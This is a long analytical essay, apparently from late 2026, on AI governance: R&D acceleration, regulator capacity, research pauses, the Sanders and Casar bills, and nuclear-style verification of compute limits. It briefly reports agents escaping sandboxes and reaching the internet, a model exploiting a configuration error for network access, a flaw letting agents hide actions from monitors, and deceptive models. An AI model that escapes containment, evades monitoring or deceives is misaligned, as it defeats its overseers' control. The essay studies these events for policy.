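The best available evidence for premise 2 comes from METR's 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, published in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI's role in the research but called that figure uncertain.

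Outsiders could not have seen much of this acceleration. METR's estimate draws on three then-unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone with access only to the public models could have argued that the underlying pace had not changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that policymakers struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the companies.

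The report has serious limits. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's broader estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, and that the benchmarks cover easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish defended the removal by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but without the evidence readers have to trust METR's judgement. A government evaluator with a legal right to the data and a duty to keep it secret could have checked the evidence without publishing it.

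Part of Collingridge's dilemma is therefore less severe for AI than it looks. Some of the missing knowledge is already in company records, which a regulator could demand to see. Nobody has the rest yet. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". OpenAI's leaders did not understand the server outage that preceded the July break-in. Regulators who only collect paperwork would miss what the developers miss, so they need to run their own tests.

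Governments can do some of this without special access. Kornbluh reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as attackers and got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid. Each took less than 12 hours. But the public could already use those chatbots, so such a test comes too late to inform the decision whether to release them.

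### Acting before the harm

Knowing about a danger is useful only if someone can still do something about it. A government prevents a harm if

time to find out + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm

New laws mostly help governments decide faster, because officials who already have the power to suspend a model don't need to ask parliament for it. Expertise and reporting rules help governments find out about problems sooner. In the Australian case, OpenAI emailed the agency 83 days after the agent's intrusion. Faster legislation would not have shortened that delay, but a duty to report incidents promptly might have shortened it by many days.

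Premise 3 explains why the deadline matters. Most of the known damage in 2026 was repairable, and the worst harms that governments discuss have not happened. The European Commission's list of systemic risks includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents and loss of control. A reader can accept the premise without accepting a forecast of catastrophe, because deaths in a bombing are irreversible and a developer cannot recall published weights. The premise justifies preparing for harms of that kind, but not treating every chatbot fault as an emergency.

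### What the overseers have

The main American overseer is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The table compares it with its British and European counterparts and the NRC.

| Body | Size | What it can compel |
| --- | --- | --- |
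| CAISI | $10 million a year, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | Nothing; companies cooperate voluntarily |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year before the October 2026 budget | Nothing directly |
| EU AI Office | About 145 staff in summer 2026, some 35 to 40 of them on the most capable models | Access to models, safety measures, withdrawal from the EU market, fines |
| NRC | Just under 3,000 staff and roughly $1 billion a year in the mid-2020s | Inspections and repairs; it can refuse or suspend a licence |

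FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI's $10 million in funding was unchanged from the two previous fiscal years. A House bill would give the center $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will need closer to $100 million. AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found in November that the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

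Mint's *AI oversight* describes Britain's AI Security Institute as the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. In October the government announced another £120 million for it, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a further £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents.

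CNA puts the AI industry's spending on computing infrastructure at hundreds of billions of dollars, and $100 billion is 10,000 times CAISI's yearly allocation. The ratio overstates the problem, because most of that money buys chips and an evaluator doesn't have to train a model to test it. METR's small team learned a good deal about the July break-in because OpenAI gave it access. The NRC's budget is also an imperfect comparison, since the agency inspects more than 90 large reactors, but it shows what a government will pay to regulate a technology it takes seriously. Fees from the companies the NRC regulates cover most of the cost.

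CAISI has had problems besides funding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models earlier in 2026. CAISI seems to have tested a model days before it went offline, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers and business leaders were fighting over. The United States had some expertise and some power, but the officials with the power did not have to listen to the experts. Britain's institute also has no direct regulatory powers, but it passes its findings to other agencies, and developers credit it in their safety documents with discovering several vulnerabilities.

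The EU has the opposite difficulty, in that it has the powers but may lack the staff to use them. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that EU enforcers can demand access to a model, order its withdrawal and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the responsible unit when the powers took effect. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described 38 people as additional staff for the AI Office, but the Times still put the unit at about 40 in late September. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* says the unit will probably need more than 150.

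### Expertise in 1946

U.S. officials understood reactors before there was a private nuclear industry to regulate. The army had run the Manhattan Project, and the Atomic Energy Commission, created by Congress's first atomic energy law in 1946, took over its laboratories and plants. Universities and firms such as DuPont had employed many of the scientists and engineers, but the government had paid for the work and controlled the secrets. RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023) describes how the government kept the technology almost entirely for military use until the 1950s, then admitted private business for fear of falling behind.

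AI companies developed the expertise first, and governments now have to get it from them. Nuclear history supports the claim that a regulator needs people who understand the technology, but it doesn't show how to recruit them when companies compete for the same people. Expertise inside government also didn't guarantee foresight. RSIS traces the call for nuclear regulation to the physicist Alvin Weinberg's testimony to a Senate committee in December 1945, four months after the bombing of Hiroshima.

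### Objections and replies

Advocates of light regulation worry that early rules will lock in the wrong target. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls for legislation that addresses core concerns without sacrificing innovation. The AI Act supports the worry, since its drafters were thinking of facial recognition and then had to deal with chatbots and agents. This is a stronger argument against writing detailed rules early than against building expertise early. Collingridge did not recommend waiting. In Genus and Stirling's account, he wanted decisions that people can correct cheaply, several technical options instead of dependence on one, and systems that tolerate error. For AI, a law could give a regulator access to models and let it revise the compute threshold each year. A provisional rule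 can still become entrenched, especially if large companies find that it keeps out smaller ones.

Liability may remove the need for governments to foresee many ordinary harms from AI. If courts make developers pay for the harm their models cause, developers have a reason to take precautions, and they know better than any official which precautions would work. Kornbluh gives Anthropic's valuation as $1.5 trillion, so a large award of damages would not bankrupt it. But a victim has to know of the harm before suing, and the Australian agency did not. Compensation also can't restore lives, and a developer has too little reason to be careful if it could cause more damage than its assets would cover. The threat of lawsuits works better where an agency investigates incidents and preserves evidence, so governments can use both liability and oversight.

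Companies could capture the agency meant to oversee them. CAISI's staff have received requests to report informally to a White House office, and critics quoted by AP fear that officials could mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. But an agency without experts is vulnerable too, because it has to believe what companies tell it. One partial remedy may be to separate regulation from promotion. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up and gave regulation to the new NRC. CAISI sits in a department whose main mission is economic growth, and Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it elsewhere. Publishing test results again would also help.

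In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) expects that agencies that use AI themselves will use the added capacity to produce better-looking justifications for the same decisions, unless they become accountable for outcomes. Nick Caputo, the legal scholar he is answering, agrees that agencies need the right incentives. This weakens any argument that calls only for bigger budgets. An agency could hire a hundred good evaluators and still achieve little if no official had to act on their findings or explain why not.

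Governments also cannot match private pay. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that experts in testing could easily earn more in companies, and Dagens PS blames the EU's rigid salaries for slow hiring. Kratsios wants to recruit people for limited "tours of duty", which brings in current knowledge but may leave officials thinking about their next employer. According to Transformer, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, was CAISI's head of AI safety in July. In November, Kornbluh described him as a member of OpenAI's board. Governments could pay a small group much more than the usual scale. A hundred evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year before computing costs, half of what Obernolte thinks CAISI will need. But pay doesn't explain all of CAISI's losses. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher,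 four days after he started.

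## Whether AI research can be paused

A pause would give governments time to hire evaluators and write rules before the next models arrive, which is much of its appeal. But people use "pause" to mean several different measures, most of which would let a large part of AI research continue.

### What stops and what continues

A pause is a temporary stop to a specified kind of AI development. A company can pause its own work, as OpenAI did twice in 2026, or a government can order a moratorium, which makes every company stop. A hold on release keeps a finished model from customers. A permanent ban forbids a type of system indefinitely, so only a new law could lift it. Pacing limits how fast capability grows without stopping development, for example by allowing only a modest increase in compute from one model to the next.

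| Measure | Training | Internal use | Release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company's voluntary pause | Stops for the runs the company chooses | May stop | Usually continues for finished models |
| Hold on release | Continues | Continues | Stops for one model |
| Government moratorium | Stops for every developer the law covers | Depends on the law | Usually stops for new models |
| Permanent ban | Stops for one type of system | Stops for that type | Stops for that type |
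| Pacing | Continues in smaller or slower steps | Continues | Continues, perhaps later |

Whether a pause covers internal use matters more than it did a few years ago. If a pause only holds back release, staff can still use the new model to design its successor. If it only stops training, they can still use their best existing model for that work.

These measures don't normally stop scientists from publishing their methods. If researchers publish a way to train the same model with half the compute, every developer will be closer to the frontier when the pause ends.

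Some politicians want to stop data centre construction instead of research. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt building until Congress passes AI safeguards. Training could continue in existing data centres, so frontier research would slow only once companies ran short of capacity. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that local voters approved about 33 restrictions on data centres in November. Their main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure, so the votes are weak evidence of support for a research pause.

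### Research stoppages before AI

Scientists and governments have stopped parts of other fields before.

| Attempt | What stopped | How long it lasted | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Szilard's appeal, 1939 | Publication of some results on fission | About two months | A French group refused and published |
| American physicists' self-censorship, from 1940 | Publication of sensitive papers on uranium | About two years | Wartime government secrecy replaced it |
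| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | American, British and Soviet test explosions | Almost three years | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Test ban treaty, 1963 | Explosions in the air, in space and under water | Still in force | |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A few types of experiment | About seven months | The Asilomar conference agreed on precautions |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | New US government funding for some virus experiments | Just over three years | The government set up a review procedure |

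Leo Szilard wanted to stop publication, not research. Early in 1939 he asked physicists in America and France not to publish results on the neutrons that fission releases, because those results would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and Szilard and his colleagues in New York then published their own results.

Leo Szilard's campaign to keep fission research secret had more success in 1940, when Europe was at war. Journal editors began sending papers on uranium to a committee of American physicists, and authors held back the sensitive ones. One unpublished measurement showed that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on scarce heavy water instead, although historians disagree about how much this hindered them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy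 Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had disappeared from the journals, inferred that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

The 1958 nuclear test moratorium consisted of parallel announcements by three governments, without a treaty or inspectors. France did not join and tested its first bomb in 1960. Weapons laboratories kept working, and Los Alamos ran experiments with tiny nuclear yields that American officials did not count as tests. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. The United States followed two weeks later. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out more tests than in any other year.

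The 1963 treaty has lasted much longer, partly because it restricts less. It forbids the explosions that spread the most fallout and that other countries can most easily detect. This did a great deal for public health but little to slow weapons research, because underground tests remained legal. The United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

Biologists came closest to a real research pause. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists join together from different organisms. These included experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, but that the most dangerous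 experiments should still wait.

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible. The pause affected 21 projects, and officials later let about ten of them continue. It did not apply to privately funded or foreign laboratories. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review of risky proposals.

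These episodes give some support to an AI pause that covers particular activities and ends when rules are ready, but less to a general halt, which none of them involved. Pausing was also easier in biology. Berg's group included people who did the experiments, most of the field depended on public grants, and nobody stood to lose billions of dollars by waiting a few months. Cutting off public money, which worked in 2014, would have little effect on companies that pay for their own training runs.

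### From the open letter to the pauses of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no laboratory stopped. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thought six months was far too short. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. In October 2025 the institute called instead for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports building it.

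OpenAI made the first substantial pauses after losing control of its agents in the July break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI presented the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not only a reaction to the break-in.

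OpenAI began another pause in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the company's announcement to 23 October, three weeks after the restart. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* counts this as OpenAI's second pause in three months.

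Such short stops slow progress only slightly. If the time horizon doubles every 196 days, METR's long-run estimate, an 11-day delay forgoes growth of about 4 per cent. With a four-month doubling time, it forgoes about 6 per cent. The pause gave OpenAI time to have teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before resuming training.

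During that summer's troubles, the heads of rival companies also came to support slowing down. On 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which calls for pacing rather than a halt. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the speed of progress, and that countries cooperate. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed with him about slowing down.

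Two days later, President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Established companies do sometimes welcome rules that burden smaller rivals more, so their support is weak evidence that a rule is wise. But their support doesn't suggest that the danger is invented, and OpenAI's pauses had already delayed its work and cost it money.

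### The Sanders and Casar bills

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a moratorium and a permanent ban in the same law. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the Senate bill, S. 5493, was introduced on 23 September and the House bill, H.R. 10538, on 24 September.

The moratorium would cover AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (adapt through further training) such a system, or deploy one that was not already on the market. Read literally, this would also stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous fault, so the bill would need an exception for such repairs.

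Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that after the moratorium, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

The ban on superintelligence would remain, but the definition of superintelligence changed within weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The version in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The later definition is better because, under the earlier one, a prosecutor could have argued that existing models already matched people at a broad range of tasks. A court would still have to decide what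 counts as most domains.

Casar also wants to ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Researchers have already observed models deceiving people in tests, so the ban could cover many of today's frontier models unless regulators set a high threshold for what counts as deception.

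The sponsors compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and The Standard reports that some offenders could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution. These penalties would probably deter executives of American companies, who are easy to find and have a lot to lose. The penalties also make vague definitions more dangerous, since a researcher could go to prison over a disputed reading of "deceive".

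The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that favours an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but asked for a more measured approach. The narrower, bipartisan Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend one company's development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk".

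The Sanders and Casar bills were both still in committee after the November elections. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original backers, wants her party to take up the pause on the first day of the new Congress. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto them, and he told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

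### How a compute threshold ages

Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or twice the bill's threshold, and that of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶, or 50 times the threshold. The moratorium would therefore cover models well below the 2026 frontier, including models of a size that companies were training four years earlier.

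It would not stay there, because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability needs. If efficiency improves by a constant factor each year, the time until a capability needs only a given fraction of its original compute is

years = log(reduction in compute) ÷ log(yearly improvement in efficiency)

If efficiency triples every year, the same capability needs a tenth of the compute after log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, that takes about 1.3 years. The table applies the formula to the two models, counting from when each needed the compute shown.

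| Model | Estimated compute | Multiple of threshold | Falls below it at threefold yearly gains | At sixfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 | After about 8 months | After about 5 months |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 | After about 3.6 years | After about 2.2 years |

Training a model with 10²⁵ operations takes about 29 days on 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, 1,000 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time. A company that could not afford a frontier data centre might be able to afford 1,000 chips.

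The threefold and sixfold rates are assumptions, and the real rate is hard to measure because new methods improve some abilities more than others. Some improvements also work only at large scale, and a moratorium might slow their discovery because nobody could test them in a large training run.

The bill has the head of the new department adjust the threshold every year to keep it from becoming outdated. If efficiency triples each year, the department would have to lower the threshold to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two to keep the permitted capability constant. Each cut would bring more developers under the law, eventually including universities. This is manageable for a one-year moratorium but a serious weakness in a permanent ban, because the number of people able to break the law would grow every year.

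### The case for a pause

The argument for a pause needs five premises:

1. The danger from continued development is serious.
2. Developers and governments would use the extra time to make AI safer.
3. A rule can pick out the dangerous work.
4. Enough developers would comply.
5. Progress would not simply rebound afterwards.

A pause is worth having if

(risk without a pause − risk with one) × harm > cost of the delay

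How dangerous AI is affects the size of the possible harm and the risk without a pause. Whether a pause would reduce that risk depends on the other premises. People who agree that AI could be catastrophic can therefore disagree about a pause, and often do.

Sceptics who doubt that AI will lead to catastrophe can also argue that delay harms people. Casar himself hopes AI will bring medical breakthroughs, and delaying a good medicine by a year would mean more deaths, even if no one could identify the victims. Supporters of a pause usually reply that a small chance of an enormous and permanent harm can outweigh a large but temporary loss. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, went much further when he endorsed the bill, calling existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Such statements show that some insiders are deeply worried, but they aren't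 reliable estimates of the probability. The case is strongest for a short pause, because even a modest chance of disaster would justify the harm from a brief delay.

How well people would use a pause depends on the problem they have to solve. Safety researchers need capable models to study, so a pause that switched everything off would also stop their work. OpenAI dealt with this in August by moving safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. During its September stop, the company made concrete repairs within 11 days but did not find every weakness in its defences. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that they had found further weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI had since patched its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

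A short pause is useful for fixing security holes because engineers can look for them, close them and test the result. Nobody knows how long it would take to make a much more capable model reliably do what its developers intend, and Yudkowsky fears it could take decades. The Sanders and Casar moratorium would end when a department had staff and rules, which might happen well before anyone solved that problem. Rules could still help by stopping a company from going ahead without evidence of safety. But if solving the problem takes decades, a one-year pause mostly postpones the decision about whether to go ahead.

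Legislators will also identify dangerous work less precisely than a company can. OpenAI could single out runs with tools and internet access because it knew what its own systems were doing. A law based on training compute will stop some harmless runs and miss some dangerous ones, including attacks by models already below the threshold. Berg's group faced a similar difficulty in 1974, when nobody knew which experiments were dangerous, so it drew a rough line and revised it within a year. That precedent is a reasonable defence of a crude threshold in a temporary measure, but not much of a defence in a permanent one.

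Compliance is harder because many of the promises are conditional. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. If both men mean it, each company could prefer a joint pause and still keep training because it can't be sure the others would stop. A domestic law would remove that uncertainty between American companies, but it would not bind Chinese ones, which matters most for a long pause. OpenAI paused twice on its own for short periods, presumably because it could stay at the frontier despite a delay of days.

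The last worry is that developers would save up their progress and release it all at once. Suppose that training compute normally grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. Together they raise effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips, twelvefold a year, or about 3.5-fold in six months. The effect of a six-month moratorium on large runs then depends on what else continues:

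- If companies keep buying chips and improving their methods, the first run afterwards can use 3.5 times as much effective compute as the last one before. It lands where the trend would have been anyway, so the pause has gained no lasting delay.
- If they keep buying chips but research on methods stops, effective compute only doubles, and they end up nearly three months behind the trend.
- If both stop, they end up six months behind.

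The first case may even be worse than no pause in one respect, because without the moratorium companies might have made the same progress in two smaller steps and learned from the intermediate model. Similarly, the weapons laboratories accumulated three years of untested designs during the break in nuclear testing, which helps explain the record number of tests in 1962.

Supporters of a pause can reply that even if progress fully rebounds, nobody trains a more capable model for six months, and that regulators could limit the size of the first step afterwards. Both points are sound, but the limit would have to be in force on the day the pause ended. Nothing was ready to replace the nuclear test moratorium when it ended in 1961. The biologists at Asilomar had agreed on their precautions before they resumed their research.

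## Whether a limit on AI training could be verified

OpenAI could check its own pauses without inspectors. When a limit also binds a rival company or country, each side wants evidence that the other is complying. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examines how governments obtained such evidence about nuclear weapons. It concludes that, with certain preparations, checking large training runs would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. Those preparations are substantial. Researchers would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing company secrets, and governments would have to start an incomplete inspection system early so that they could close its gaps quickly once they agreed on a limit.

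### How nuclear safeguards work

The tutorial by NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear security, and the IAEA's own description break safeguards down into roughly these steps:

1. The state measures the material that its plants receive, produce, ship and lose, and declares the totals to the IAEA.
2. Inspectors count and weigh items, test them with radiation detectors, and send small samples to IAEA laboratories.
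3. They seal containers and leave cameras running, so that nobody can move material unnoticed between visits. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge".
4. They balance the books for each plant.
5. If the books don't balance, they question the operator, measure again and ask for more access. If the state refuses, the IAEA's board can refer it to the UN Security Council.

The sum in step 4 is

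material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant opens the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 90 kg. It should have 210 kg left. If inspectors find 207 kg, the missing 3 kg may be a measurement error, residue in the pipes or a theft.

Inspectors judge how much a gap matters by comparing it with the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing. At a very large plant, measurement error alone can exceed them. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. This is one reason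 inspectors also use seals and cameras.

Inspectors also have to notice a theft before the thief can finish a bomb. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb parts, 1 to 3 months if the material was in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months if it started with low-enriched uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center quotes the agency's rule that detection times should roughly match these periods, so inspectors need to check most often the material that can be turned into bomb parts fastest.

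The glossary also lists ways a state can cheat, such as falsifying its records, replacing missing fuel with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. An AI company could use much the same methods with chips.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

In the 1980s Iraq passed its routine inspections while secretly building equipment to enrich uranium, some of it at a research centre that inspectors regularly visited. The inspectors checked declared material and seldom looked elsewhere. The world learned how large the programme was only after Iraq's defeat in 1991.

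The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement whose standard text dates from 1997. It gives inspectors more information and access to more places, so they can look for undeclared activities. According to the IAEA, 137 of the 182 states with safeguards on all their nuclear material had a protocol in force in 2024, and the agency could conclude for only 75 of those that all the material was in peaceful use. Inspectors did better when they returned to Iraq, reporting in early 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. American searches after the invasion found none either.

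In 1992 North Korea declared that it had extracted a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but IAEA samples indicated that it had done so several times. It refused to let inspectors into two waste sites that could have helped settle the question. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its known plutonium production under IAEA monitoring. The deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb. The IAEA (2020) reported that in 2019 it was still monitoring developments there and preparing for a possible return.

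Nuclear inspectors knew a lot about Iran's enriched uranium until they lost access. They inspected almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60 per cent, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

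Iran had already been restricting inspections for years. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) believes it cannot restore its continuous record of Iran's centrifuge production.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026. By mid-November Iran had let inspectors back into its Bushehr power station but not into the bombed sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency said it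 did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels where Iran stored enriched uranium, but inspectors could not check the stock without going inside.

In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In November the agency said it could not rule out a diversion of declared material, which is not a finding that one took place.

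Routine accounting of nuclear material missed Iraq's secret equipment, but it caught North Korea's false declaration and measured Iran's stock closely. Neither North Korea nor Iran could be made to keep admitting inspectors. Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. A register of AI data centres would also give an enemy a list of targets, so a government that fears sabotage would have a reason to leave its best site off the register.

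### How many chips a forbidden run needs

There is no official significant quantity for AI, but the arithmetic for one is easy:

chips = operations in the run ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds)

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 32,000 such chips to finish in that time, and a run of 10²⁵ needs about 3,200.

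| Length of run | Chips for 10²⁶ operations | Chips for 10²⁵ operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | about 96,000 | about 9,600 |
| 90 days | about 32,000 | about 3,200 |
| One year | about 7,900 | about 790 |

At about one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, the larger 90-day run would draw 32 megawatts, enough for more than 25,000 American homes. If each chip costs $30,000 to $40,000, the chips alone would cost about $1 billion or more. A company could hardly hide such a site from its own government, but a government might hide one from other countries by putting it inside a military base or a large factory with its own power supply.

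Even if the site were in the open and foreign analysts found it on satellite images, they would need to get inside to learn what the chips were doing.

The run of 10²⁵ operations is far easier to hide. It would draw about three megawatts, which an ordinary factory can use, and the chips would fit in a corner of a commercial data centre. Satellites and electricity meters would help little, so inspectors would have to rely on records of who bought the chips. The Sanders and Casar bills set their threshold at 10²⁵ operations. That threshold may be workable within the country, where the government can search premises and protect whistleblowers, but it would be very hard to verify in a treaty.

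Someone evading the limit could also spread the larger run over a year and use a quarter of the chips, though the model might be out of date when finished. Faster chips reduce the number needed in proportion to their speed.

### Counting chips and checking their use

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry and colleagues argue, like Belfield, that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Because chips are scarce and countable, governments could keep records of them like those kept for nuclear material. Factories would record each chip's serial number, owners would report every sale, and inspectors would compare the register with the chips on site.

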